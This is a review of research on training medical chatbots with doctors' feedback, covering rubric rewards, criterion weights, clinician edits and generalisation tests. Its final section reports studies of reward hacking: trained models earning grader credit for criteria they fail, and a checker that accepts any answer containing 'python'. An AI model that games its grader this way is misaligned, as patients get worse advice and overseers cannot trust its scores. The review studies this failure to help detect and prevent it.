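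*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives an informal mathematical argument for why training on overall verdicts takes so many comparisons. If a verdict combines K equally important qualities, differences in the other qualities act as noise around the one the developer wants to teach. The signal about that quality is then roughly proportional to 1/K², so with ten qualities it is about a hundredth as strong as it would be if the judge compared the replies on that quality alone.

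### Rubrics

With a rubric, the doctor states what matters and how much. The grader's verdicts usually become a reward through a weighted average:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. When a criterion describes an error, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) sets cⱼ to 1 if the answer avoids the error, so every weight is positive.

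Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin tells a chatbot that his knee is hot and swollen. A rubric written by a doctor gives the chatbot's response 5 points for referring him urgently, 3 for asking how long the knee has been swollen and 2 for home-care advice. It deducts 5 points for recommending ibuprofen, which can cause dangerous bleeding in someone on warfarin. For training, that penalty becomes 5 points for avoiding the drug, so the maximum score is 15.

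The model writes three answers. Answer A leaves out the home-care advice. Answer B includes it but recommends ibuprofen. Answer C meets every criterion but also includes the false claim that a joint can't be infected without a fever. That claim might persuade him to stay at home, but no criterion covers it.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers him urgently | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
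| Asks how long | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives home-care advice | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Avoids ibuprofen | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 10 | 15 |
| Reward | | 0.87 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Advantage | | +0.16 | −1.30 | +1.14 |

The last row is the number that reaches the model. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the training program compares each reward with those of the whole group of answers to the same question:

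advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean reward is 0.844 and the standard deviation is 0.137, so answer A has an advantage of (0.867 − 0.844) ÷ 0.137, or about +0.16. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It therefore reinforces answer C most strongly, even though that answer contains a false claim. The same advantage applies to every token of an answer, so the sentence about fever becomes more likely along with the good advice around it.

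The training signal also weights the criteria differently than the doctor did. All three answers refer the man urgently and ask how long his knee has been swollen, so those criteria raise every reward equally and cancel out when the program subtracts the mean. The model therefore learns nothing about urgent referral from these answers, even though no criterion in the rubric is worth more points. Answer C gets a higher reward than answer A only because of the home-care advice, the criterion to which the doctor gave the fewest points.

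An answer's advantage also depends on the other answers in its group. If the model had written only A and C, their advantages would be −1 and +1, and training would make A, the answer without the false claim, less likely. In practice the groups are larger (Gunjal and colleagues used 16 answers to each question, and Yazdani and colleagues used eight), which makes such results less extreme. But the false claim still doesn't lower an answer's score, because no criterion covers it.

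HealthBench subtracts points for faults instead of awarding points for avoiding them, so the three answers would score 80%, 50% and 100%. Their advantages would be the same, because the two scales differ only by a fixed shift and stretch. The two methods can give different advantages if the developer raises negative scores to zero, as the scoring code in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) does. Answers that would have scored below zero then all score zero, so the training signal is the same for the worst of them as for the rest.

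### Comparing the signals

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, compared several of these signals by training the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing it on 1,000 others. The model scored 20.4% after supervised fine-tuning on expert answers. It scored 23.9% after reinforcement learning in which a grader marked each answer out of ten without a rubric, and 31.7% when the grader was also shown a reference answer. With the physicians' own rubrics, the model scored 34.8%.

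Rubrics that a language model wrote from the reference answers did about as well, at 35.9%. When the model wrote them without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. A good answer therefore seems to contain most of what the physicians' rubrics added. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed marking against a reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points.

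HealthBench somewhat favours models trained on rubrics, because it also marks answers with rubrics. It would take separate evidence to show whether the training carries over to less familiar cases. In these rubric runs, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave a single mark instead of adding up points for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better overall than a fixed weighted sum, which they describe as brittle.

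### Where the weights come from

For their weighted sums, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model sort the criteria into categories, and they set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In one sample rubric, the language model assigned points for answering how much bicarbonate to give a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. An answer gets 5 points for using the right formula and loses 1 for failing to mention the risk of correcting the acidity too fast. The rubric includes no reason for either number.

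In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) similarly object that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent rationale, and that the criteria have no formal link to medical evidence.

The complaint about evidence looks weaker for HealthBench Professional, a related test. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compared that test's criteria with clinical guidelines. Guidelines supported 881 (89%) of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28. A language model made most of these comparisons, with manual checks. The complaint about weights still stands, because a guideline can support a criterion without showing that it deserves 7 points rather than 3.

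Some direct evidence suggests that experts' weights are unreliable. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. Across the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the average correlation was only about 0.20. The correlation was negative in ten of those rubrics, where the weights tended to favour criteria the panel thought less necessary.

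Poor weights may do less harm than this suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% when the labels were included. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) found that a benchmark's official weights did worse than equal weights in four of ten settings and no differently in two. One reason is that a criterion's effect on the ranking is its weight multiplied by how much the answers differ on it. This is why urgent referral had no effect in the knee example.

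These results resemble Dawes's finding that equal weights often do well when every piece of information points the same way. Equal weights work poorly when one criterion matters far more than the others. Answers A and B each meet three of the four criteria, so equal weights would give them the same score, although B could cause a serious bleed. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) shows similar cases in which minor points of style together outweigh a factual error.

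Chen and colleagues propose deriving rubrics from guidelines. Their software starts from a lung cancer guideline, follows its references back through three layers of citations, and drafts criteria from those sources. It sorts desirable content into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have, and errors into four levels of harm. An error at the highest level, such as recommending a contraindicated drug, sets the whole score to zero. They built this as a test, but if the same rule were used in training and set B's reward to zero in the knee example, the advantages of A, B and C would be about +0.55, −1.40 and +0.85. A's advantage would be much higher than before, but C's would still be the highest.

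Guidelines can't supply everything a rubric needs. Someone still has to decide how many nice-to-have items are worth one must-have item. Also, 150 of HealthBench Professional's 1,135 criteria were left out of the comparison as non-clinical. These concern matters such as formatting or asking for more context, and the runner's case required asking for context.

Yazdani and colleagues estimate statistically what each criterion reveals about an answer. They use item response theory, which exam boards use to allow for some questions being harder than others:

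P(answer meets criterion j) = F(aⱼ × (z − bⱼ))

Here z is the answer's overall quality, bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply the criterion separates better answers from worse ones, and F turns the result into a probability. A small network predicts aⱼ and bⱼ from the question and the criterion's wording. The program then finds the z that best fits all the verdicts and uses it as the reward. This method can distinguish an answer that recommends ibuprofen from one that is perfect except for omitting the urgent referral, while ordinary point scoring would give both 10 out of 15.

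Models trained this way met an average of 1.7 percentage points more criteria across four datasets than models trained on ordinary points. The gain is small, and each condition had only one training run. The method also assumes that all the criteria in a rubric measure the same quality, which is doubtful because an answer can be both thorough and dangerous. A criterion that separates answers well also may not matter to the patient.

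Changing the rubric's weights during training makes better use of the rubric, but it also can't correct the doctor's priorities. *MetaRubric* (2026) and *CompoWorld* (2026) both move weight towards criteria that the model still fails, so that it doesn't keep collecting reward for what it already does well. In CompoWorld's runs, which trained general-purpose agents, this raised the score from about 0.70 to 0.75 near the end of the period shown.

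Developers could fit the weights to outcomes. For coding agents, *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) searches for weights that rank attempts in the same order as their eventual outcomes. A medical version would need reliable records of what happened to the patients.

### Edits to a draft

Many doctors already correct text written by AI as part of their work. For example, some clinics use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the notes, which the doctor edits before signing. The edits cost the developer little because the doctor needs correct notes anyway.

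*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use an edit. The developer can treat the edited text as an example answer and apply the supervised loss. They can also treat it as the winner of a comparison with the draft and apply DPO, which makes sense if the doctor improved the draft without making it ideal. Finally, they can count the changes and train the model to write drafts that need fewer of them.

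The number of changes a doctor makes to a draft is a crude measure of how bad the draft was. Changing "give ibuprofen" to "do not give ibuprofen" is a tiny edit that may prevent a bleed, while turning a paragraph into bullet points changes far more of the text and may reflect only the doctor's taste.

Using the edited text as an example answer carries a different risk, because doctors often know things the model was never told. Suppose the runner's doctor phones her, learns about the flight from Singapore and adds it to the note. The edit is correct, but if the model's copy of the record doesn't mention the flight, training the model to reproduce the edit teaches it to invent details.

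*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined an AI product's draft notes from 30,000 appointments and found that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support.

Those notes are private, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial dataset to test the effect on training. They had three small models draft summaries of hospital stays, then used GPT-5.5 to edit the drafts towards the clinicians' actual summaries. Training on the raw edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the records. On a five-point accuracy scale, one model fell from 3.39 to 1.94 and another from 2.92 to 1.95. The third, which started at 2.32, fell by only 0.18.

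They then had GPT-5.5 label each edit, reversed the ones that the records didn't support, and retrained the models. This kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight, they judged the original model's summary more faithful than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on the filtered edits was judged at least as faithful as the original in nine.

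Ten stays is a small sample, and simulated edits may differ from real ones. The labelling was also imperfect. For one model's drafts, GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians in 78% of cases on whether the records supported an edit. Someone reading an edit afterwards often can't tell why the doctor made it. GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians in only 13 of 25 cases on whether an edit was a general improvement or a personal preference, and the clinicians themselves were unanimous in 16.

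Asking the doctor to mark the faulty passage would preserve more of the reason. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) had people highlight parts of an answer and used revisions of those parts to create pairs for preference training. A model trained on these pairs did better than one trained on plain choices between two answers. The comparison wasn't quite even, because only the models trained on revisions had first learned from the finished revised answers.

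### What experts can't put into a criterion

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". This is called tacit knowledge. A doctor may sense that a reply is wrong for a particular patient before being able to say why. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) suggests that experienced teachers apply unstated criteria before or alongside a marking scheme.

Rubrics exclude more tacit knowledge than other forms of feedback, because the doctor has to put each criterion into words. Choices and written answers can reflect it. Goldberg's psychologists never had to explain how they read a questionnaire, and his formulas still reproduced much of their judgement from their ratings alone. But a model trained this way has to infer what the experts were responding to, and it may instead learn something irrelevant that happened to accompany it.

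Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared guidance based on experts' accounts of their work with guidance inferred from examples of it. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert maths tutors and condensed their accounts into three steps for responding to a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and asked it to describe how the experts think. They then had GPT-4o answer new pupils using one set of guidance or the other.

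The guidance drawn from the conversations produced replies that scored 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale. It also helped people with no experience of tutoring maths, whose replies came 0.52 points closer to the experts' than the replies of people given the interview-based steps.

Most of the improvement was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. The guidance drawn from the conversations included explicit instructions for tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, while the interview-based steps listed encouragement as one option among many. GPT-4o also did the scoring. So the study supports Polanyi's point about tone, which the tutors practised more than they described, but it is weak evidence that a model can extract the harder parts of an expert's judgement.

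Some of what rubrics miss is easy to put into words, but only after someone has seen the answer. A doctor who read answer C could quickly add a criterion saying that infected joints don't always cause a fever, but would have had no reason to think of it beforehand. The grading instructions in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) say that a rubric can list what an answer should contain but not every way it might go wrong. To discourage padded answers, they tell the grader to put more weight on the errors that the rubric does name. That would lower B's score further, but C would still get full marks unless the rubric also had a general criterion against false statements and the grader knew enough medicine to apply it.

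## Whether the training carries over to cases the model has not seen

A model trained on doctors' feedback may learn good answers only to the questions in its training set. Or it may pick up a habit, such as asking about recent travel, that also helps with questions no doctor has reviewed. Researchers test the trained model on cases left out of training to find out which has happened.

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first used supervised fine-tuning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 3,000 HealthBench questions, and held out the other 2,000. GPT-5.1 wrote three example answers to each training question after reading the rubric, a doctor's ideal answer and a model's draft. Training on these 9,000 answers raised the score on the training questions from 41.3% to about 52%, mostly in the first of two passes through the data. The score on the held-out questions fluctuated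 without a sustained gain.

The random split put the same kinds of question in the training and test sets, so the training failed to carry over even to new questions similar to those the model had seen. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the model memorised the rubrics. The way they produced the training answers may have contributed to the failure. GPT-5.1 was given the rubric when it wrote each answer, but the small model was trained on the answers without it. If GPT-5.1's answer includes a question to the runner about flights because a criterion requires it, the small model is trained to produce that question without being shown what in her message called for it. The pilot is therefore evidence against one cheap form of supervised fine-tuning, and training on doctors' own answers might work better.

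### What the physicians' revisions added

For their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues collected 7,034 medical questions that people had put to chatbots, each with answers from two models. Three physicians independently chose the better answer to each question. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs (kappa = 0.47). The physicians agreed with the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time, so doctors and laypeople apparently value different things in an answer.

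GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric for each question from the two answers and the majority's choice. One physician suggested corrections and another checked them, and they repeated this until both accepted the rubric. Three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round. In all, 111 physicians spent 632 hours on the project, a little over five minutes per question, at a cost of about $15,000.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of the small model on the drafts and on the revised rubrics. They trained another copy on rubrics based on general principles, explained below, and on 16,872 more questions.

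| Test (scores in %) | Before training | Draft rubrics | Revised rubrics | Principles and more questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 52.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 27.2 |
| Medical safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 87.2 |
| Medical reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 44.7 |
| Creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 | 61.3 |

The training questions came from a different source than HealthBench's, so this was a somewhat harder test than the pilot's random split. But most of the training questions were still ordinary health questions to a chatbot, so the HealthBench conversations were new cases of a kind the model had already seen.

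The drafts account for 6.3 points of the 10.4-point gain on HealthBench, and the revisions for the other 4.1. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, the revisions added only 1.7 points. Lyu and colleagues write that the doctors' supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the model trained on drafts scored 3.6 points higher on the safety test. They give no margins of error for these scores, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

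The drafts already reflected the physicians' preferences, because GPT-5.1 saw the majority's choice before writing them. The comparison therefore measures only what revision adds. To measure the full value of expert feedback, the researchers would have needed a run with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote without seeing any physician's choice. In the nearest comparison, by Gunjal and colleagues, physicians' rubrics did 2.8 points better than rubrics that a language model wrote without a reference answer.

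With physicians' help, the researchers condensed the recurring criteria into 119 principles that could extend the feedback to questions nobody had reviewed. They sorted the principles by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. For example, one principle for serious cases that require an examination is to state the limits of the advice, avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a low-risk next step. GPT-5.1 classified each new question, looked up the matching principles and turned them into a rubric.

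On the original 7,034 questions, these rubrics worked about as well as the revised ones (51.1% versus 51.0% on HealthBench). Adding the 16,872 questions whose rubrics no physician had checked raised the score to 52.9%. So some of what the doctors taught extended beyond the cases they reviewed. But GPT-5.1, not the small model, applied the principles to the new questions, and the small model then learned from the resulting rubrics.

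Training on a wider variety of questions also helped more than repeating the same ones. When the researchers kept the amount of computation fixed and increased the number of different questions from 1,000 to 20,000, the HealthBench Hard score rose at every step, most steeply up to 5,000.

The evidence on reasoning is weaker. The score didn't change with the drafts but rose 6.9 points with the revised rubrics. Lyu and colleagues say the gains on multi-step reasoning were not consistently significant and the method mainly improves the quality of responses. The much larger gain in creative writing supports this, because a model can't learn about fiction from medical rubrics. The model had probably become better at following instructions and organising an answer, or at producing whatever the automatic judge scored highly.

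### Supervised and preference training

The pilot and the main experiment used different questions and rubrics, so they can't show that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. Gunjal and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training both methods on the same HealthBench conversations and testing them on the same held-out ones. Reinforcement learning scored much higher, which suggests it generalises better for open-ended advice, at least when the test answers are also graded with a rubric.

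Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO, which trains a model on choices between two answers. They fine-tuned two small models on example answers, then applied DPO to the fine-tuned models, and tested every version on held-out examples. They scored three of the tasks by F1, where a perfect score is 1. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right.

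| Task | Llama 3 8B: base → supervised → DPO | Mistral 7B: base → supervised → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a urinary infection (F1) | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Choosing who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 or 0.58 → 0.66 |
| Judging whether the message is urgent (F1) | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
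| Summarising a discharge note (out of 5) | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |

(The paper gives two different figures for one of the Mistral results.)

Supervised fine-tuning was enough for the infection task, which has an explicit rule requiring both white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. It did little for triage, where the criteria are more abstract. DPO then produced clear gains in choosing who should reply and, for one of the two models, in judging urgency.

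Savage and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning strengthens simple word associations, while the wrong answers used in DPO help the model recognise more complex patterns. They didn't test this explanation. Each triage decision had only two possible labels, so the wrong answers gave DPO no extra information about the messages, although it may have used the labels better. DPO was also applied after supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers report no run that used the same extra computation for more supervised fine-tuning.

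Doctors supplied the labels only for the infection and triage tasks. One physician labelled all the patient messages, so the F1 scores for triage measure agreement with that physician. The researchers started with 2,400 messages and removed 600 that were ambiguous or needed no reply. The held-out messages were therefore new to the model but similar to those it was trained on, and they excluded some of the messages that call for the most judgement.

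The gain in summarising is harder to interpret because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and marked the results. Llama 2 wrote the rejected summaries, so a model could have improved its score by adopting GPT-4's style. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes this problem in models that interpret medical images. When the preferred answers are the reference answers from supervised training, a model trained with DPO can learn their style and get better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones while its clinical accuracy stalls.

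### New patients from the same hospital records

The harmful effects of training can also carry over to new cases. Jeong and colleagues found that training on raw edits reduced the accuracy of summaries of admissions outside the training set. This happened even as one model's score for medical terms shared with the clinicians' summaries rose from 0.229 to 0.359 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same thing happened when Jeong and colleagues trained the models on the clinicians' original summaries, so the simulated editing wasn't the only cause. As they removed more of the unsupported edits from the training data, the new summaries became more faithful, while their resemblance to the clinicians' summaries barely changed. The filtering worked even though the summaries got longer, which gives a model more chances to make errors. For one model, the average length rose from 109 words to 220.

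The number of invented statements is uncertain because some that looked invented may have come from notes missing from the dataset. The test covers only new patients in the same collection of records, and notes from another hospital would be a harder test.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, used test cases of similar novelty but far more data. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to predict the urgency level, from 1 to 5, that triage nurses at a children's hospital had given each patient, then tested it on 353 other visits to the same hospital. The model disagreed with the nurses in 51.7% of cases before training, 42.3% after training on 2,000 visits, 35.5% after 10,000, and 25.85% at the best stage of training on about 117,000.

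Expert teaching material was much less useful than the hospital's records, which show how its nurses apply the rules in the official triage handbook. Training on 245 example cases from the handbook made the model less likely to underrate urgency, but it still overrated urgency in 36.65% of visits.

A model that imitates the nurses also repeats their mistakes. In a first check of 100 test cases, physicians agreed with the nurses' level in 74%. The trained model agreed with the nurses about as often over all 353 cases, but the figures don't show whether it disagreed with them in the same cases as the physicians did, or for good reasons. Nurses at this hospital are known to overrate the urgency of many patients who belong in the middle category.

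Training reduced the most dangerous kind of error, rating a high-risk patient as less urgent, by less than the overall figures suggest. Overall agreement counts this error the same as overrating urgency. Of the 353 patients, the untrained model placed about 40 in a lower category when the nurses had considered them high-risk, and the trained model did so with about 22. GPT-4o, without any training on the hospital's data, made this mistake with only about eight, but it overrated urgency in nearly half of all visits.

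The gain also depended on the form of the input, and an unfamiliar format could remove nearly all of it, even for familiar cases. Leaving out the vital signs raised the trained model's disagreement with the nurses only from 25.85% to 29.83%. But when Aljohani and colleagues kept the same patients and added relevant passages from the triage handbook to the prompt, the trained model disagreed with the nurses in 66.19% of cases, almost as many as the untrained model with the same passages (68.47%).

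### Corrections stored as rules

Developers can also carry corrections over to new questions without changing the model's parameters. Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, built a system that answers questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records. Many answers are not in the table, so the system has to infer them from it. For example, the table may name a drug but not the protein it targets.

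When an expert corrects such an answer, the system writes a short program that reproduces the correction, then checks the program against other corrected values. It uses the program for later questions of the same type. An expert can read the program before approving it, which isn't possible with a change to millions of parameters.

The researchers gave the system corrections for 299 questions and tested it on 1,201 others. The average F1 score rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. The researchers used the reference answers as corrections and involved no experts, so the result shows how well the system reuses perfect feedback. Real experts would sometimes disagree or make mistakes.

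The questions were of 31 types, and the researchers put about a fifth of each type in the feedback set. Every held-out question was therefore new to the system, but it had already received corrections on other questions of the same type. In a harder test, the researchers drew the corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on values from the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had learned rules that worked on unfamiliar trials.

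The improvement was uneven. F1 rose from 21.0% to 93.1% on questions about dosing schedules, but changed by less than a point on 20 of the 31 question types. On the 17 questions about drugs that block the growth of blood vessels, F1 fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system applied a rule it had learned for a neighbouring question type. This drop lowered the overall average by only about 1.3 points, so a reader who saw only the average would have missed it. Roy Choudhury and colleagues say that experts should have to approve each learned rule.

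### Medical models and the models they came from

Comparing medical models with their base models gives broader but less precise evidence. Developers train medical models on different mixtures of research articles, exam questions, artificial consultations and expert feedback, so a difference from the base model shows the effect of the whole mixture rather than of expert feedback alone.

Studies from 2024 found little benefit from adapting models to medicine. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) chose the best prompt for each model instead of using the same one for all. Nearly all the medical models then failed to improve consistently on their base models. OpenBioLLM-70B had the best result, doing better than its base model in 30.8% of comparisons and tying in the rest, while Meditron-7B did worse in 76.9%. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large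 Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) found similarly little gain when the prompt included three worked examples, even on interpreting abbreviations in clinical notes.

Newer medical models have done better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 19 benchmarks with checkable answers, using a win rate that summarises how each model did against the others. Google's MedGemma had a higher win rate than its base model, Gemma 3, at both sizes tested, with 0.378 against 0.321 for the smaller version and 0.502 against 0.461 for the larger. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures for AntAngelMed and its base model, one showing a gain of 0.035 and the other a gain of 0.002.

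Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than its base model on questions with checkable answers (0.598 compared with 0.603) but higher on open-ended ones (0.568 compared with 0.516).

Improvement on exams often fails to carry over to harder material. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several medical models, including the small MedGemma, improved greatly on exam-style questions but did worse than their base models on tasks drawn from real clinical records. The training may therefore have made the models worse at handling a familiar subject in a new setting. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), a test of critical appraisal in biomedicine, only one comparison between a medical model and its base model showed a significant difference, and the base model did better.

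The model's size also affects whether the training carries over. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found that the small MedGemma diagnosed difficult cases better than its base model in most specialties. The larger version had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology.

Training on exam-style questions also doesn't seem to teach a model how to hold a consultation. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) tested three small medical models, most of them trained on structured questions and reasoning problems, and all three scored zero on HealthBench Hard. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained partly on artificial consultations. Its developers report that it scored highest on HealthBench Hard among the models they compared, and that its multiple-choice scores were at worst marginally below the base model's. These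 are the developers' own results, but they fit the wider pattern that models improve mainly on the kind of task they are trained on.

### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

Many of these results fit the claim that fine-tuning mostly brings out what the base model already knows. In the main ClinAlign experiment, performance typically stopped improving within 20 updates to the model, which leaves little room to learn new medicine. Lyu and colleagues also gave untrained models a rubric based on the principles and let them revise their own answers. Their HealthBench Hard scores rose, although the benefit levelled off after a few revisions. A model that can correct its answer when reminded what to consider probably already had much of the relevant knowledge.

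The 2024 studies also support the claim, because better prompts and a few examples often helped a general model as much as medical training did. However, prompts can't replace training that adds information. The small MedGemma may have gained more than the larger one because its base model had less medical knowledge.

The triage study is the clearest counterexample. GPT-4o disagreed with the nurses in 57% of cases, and in 48% when it had the handbook. A much older and simpler kind of neural network, trained for the task, disagreed in only 30%. This network had none of a large language model's prior knowledge for training to bring out, so it must have learned the hospital's practice mainly from the nurses' decisions.

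The claim therefore seems more accurate for general medical advice than for the habits of a particular hospital. A base model has probably learned that long flights raise the risk of a clot, even if it doesn't ask the runner about them. Feedback could train it to ask, and the same habit might help a man whose leg swells after an operation, even if no doctor has reviewed a case like his. The training would not help with a warning sign missing from both the pretraining text and the doctors' feedback.

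## How models learn to satisfy a rubric without answering better

ClinAlign's gains on HealthBench are higher scores from a grader, and these can rise without the answers getting better. Training may reinforce an answer that gets credit for a criterion it fails, or one that meets the criteria but is worse in ways the rubric leaves out. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises a score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

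Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Like Gunjal and colleagues, they work at Scale AI and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

### One grader for training, three models for checking

The researchers trained the model on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric. They did two runs that differed only in the single grader that gave the reward. One run used GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, and the other used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They also trained a pair of models on science questions in the same way.

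Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test questions. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on the training, marked the answers. The panel and the grader marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between their scores had to come from how they applied the criteria.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts. It gave credit the majority refused in 10.3% of verdicts and refused credit the majority gave in 6.8%. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% and made these two errors in 4.8% and 3.2% of verdicts, respectively.

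The panel can be wrong too. On a separate set of verdicts from medical experts, its members had F1 scores of 79.7 to 80.9 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, scored 80.2, so it matched the experts about as well as the models that checked it. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3.

### What graders credit by mistake

To find out what training was teaching the model, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria the grader had begun to credit since the last check. They calculated what share of the points for those criteria all three panel members rejected. If the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points and all three members reject criteria worth 13, the share is 65%.

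Under the weak grader, the share on medical questions rose from 39% at the start of training to 65%. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%, and some of that may come from the panel's mistakes. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75% under the weak grader and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one.

The 65% share covers only newly credited criteria, so it doesn't mean that the model earned two-thirds of all its marks falsely. The share can also rise because real improvements become rarer. HealthBench scores give a better idea of the damage. Under the weak grader, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, although the marks GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising almost to the end. Under the strong grader, the score peaked at 31.9% and finished at 31.6%. The weakly graded model lost about a fifth of its best gain but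 still finished well above its starting point.

The researchers repeated the weak-grader run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model. The larger models got higher marks from the panel, but the share of rejected credit still rose by about 25 points.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checking, concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens. Suppose a grader accepts a bad answer with probability p and rejects a good one with probability q, regardless of the wording. The training signal is then multiplied by 1 − p − q. If both probabilities are 0.1, the signal keeps 80% of its strength, and the model mostly just learns more slowly.

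But if the errors depend on the wording, the model can learn to produce that wording. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker had no such fault.

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to work out why the graders had gone wrong in 53,447 cases, and a smaller model to sort the explanations. The cases split roughly evenly among three kinds of mistake. The clinical examples below are invented.

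| Grader's mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Asks the runner about long journeys and hormonal contraception | A question about journeys only |
| Assumes something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | Tells the man on warfarin not to take ibuprofen | Advice to be careful with painkillers |
| Accepts something else on the same topic | 29.4% | States that a clot can be present without visible swelling | A statement that clots make the leg swell |

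The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same. A better grader seems to make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds.

*MetaRubric* tested more directly whether graders give credit for things an answer doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, removing the content that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. The true error rates would be lower if GPT-5.5 sometimes left some of the required content. In a separate example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation, and the criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives full credit.

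### When the rubric leaves things out

Even a grader that made no mistakes could reward worse answers if the rubric were incomplete. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the base model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained under the strong grader. The panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the base model's on 78.4% when judging the same pairs without it.

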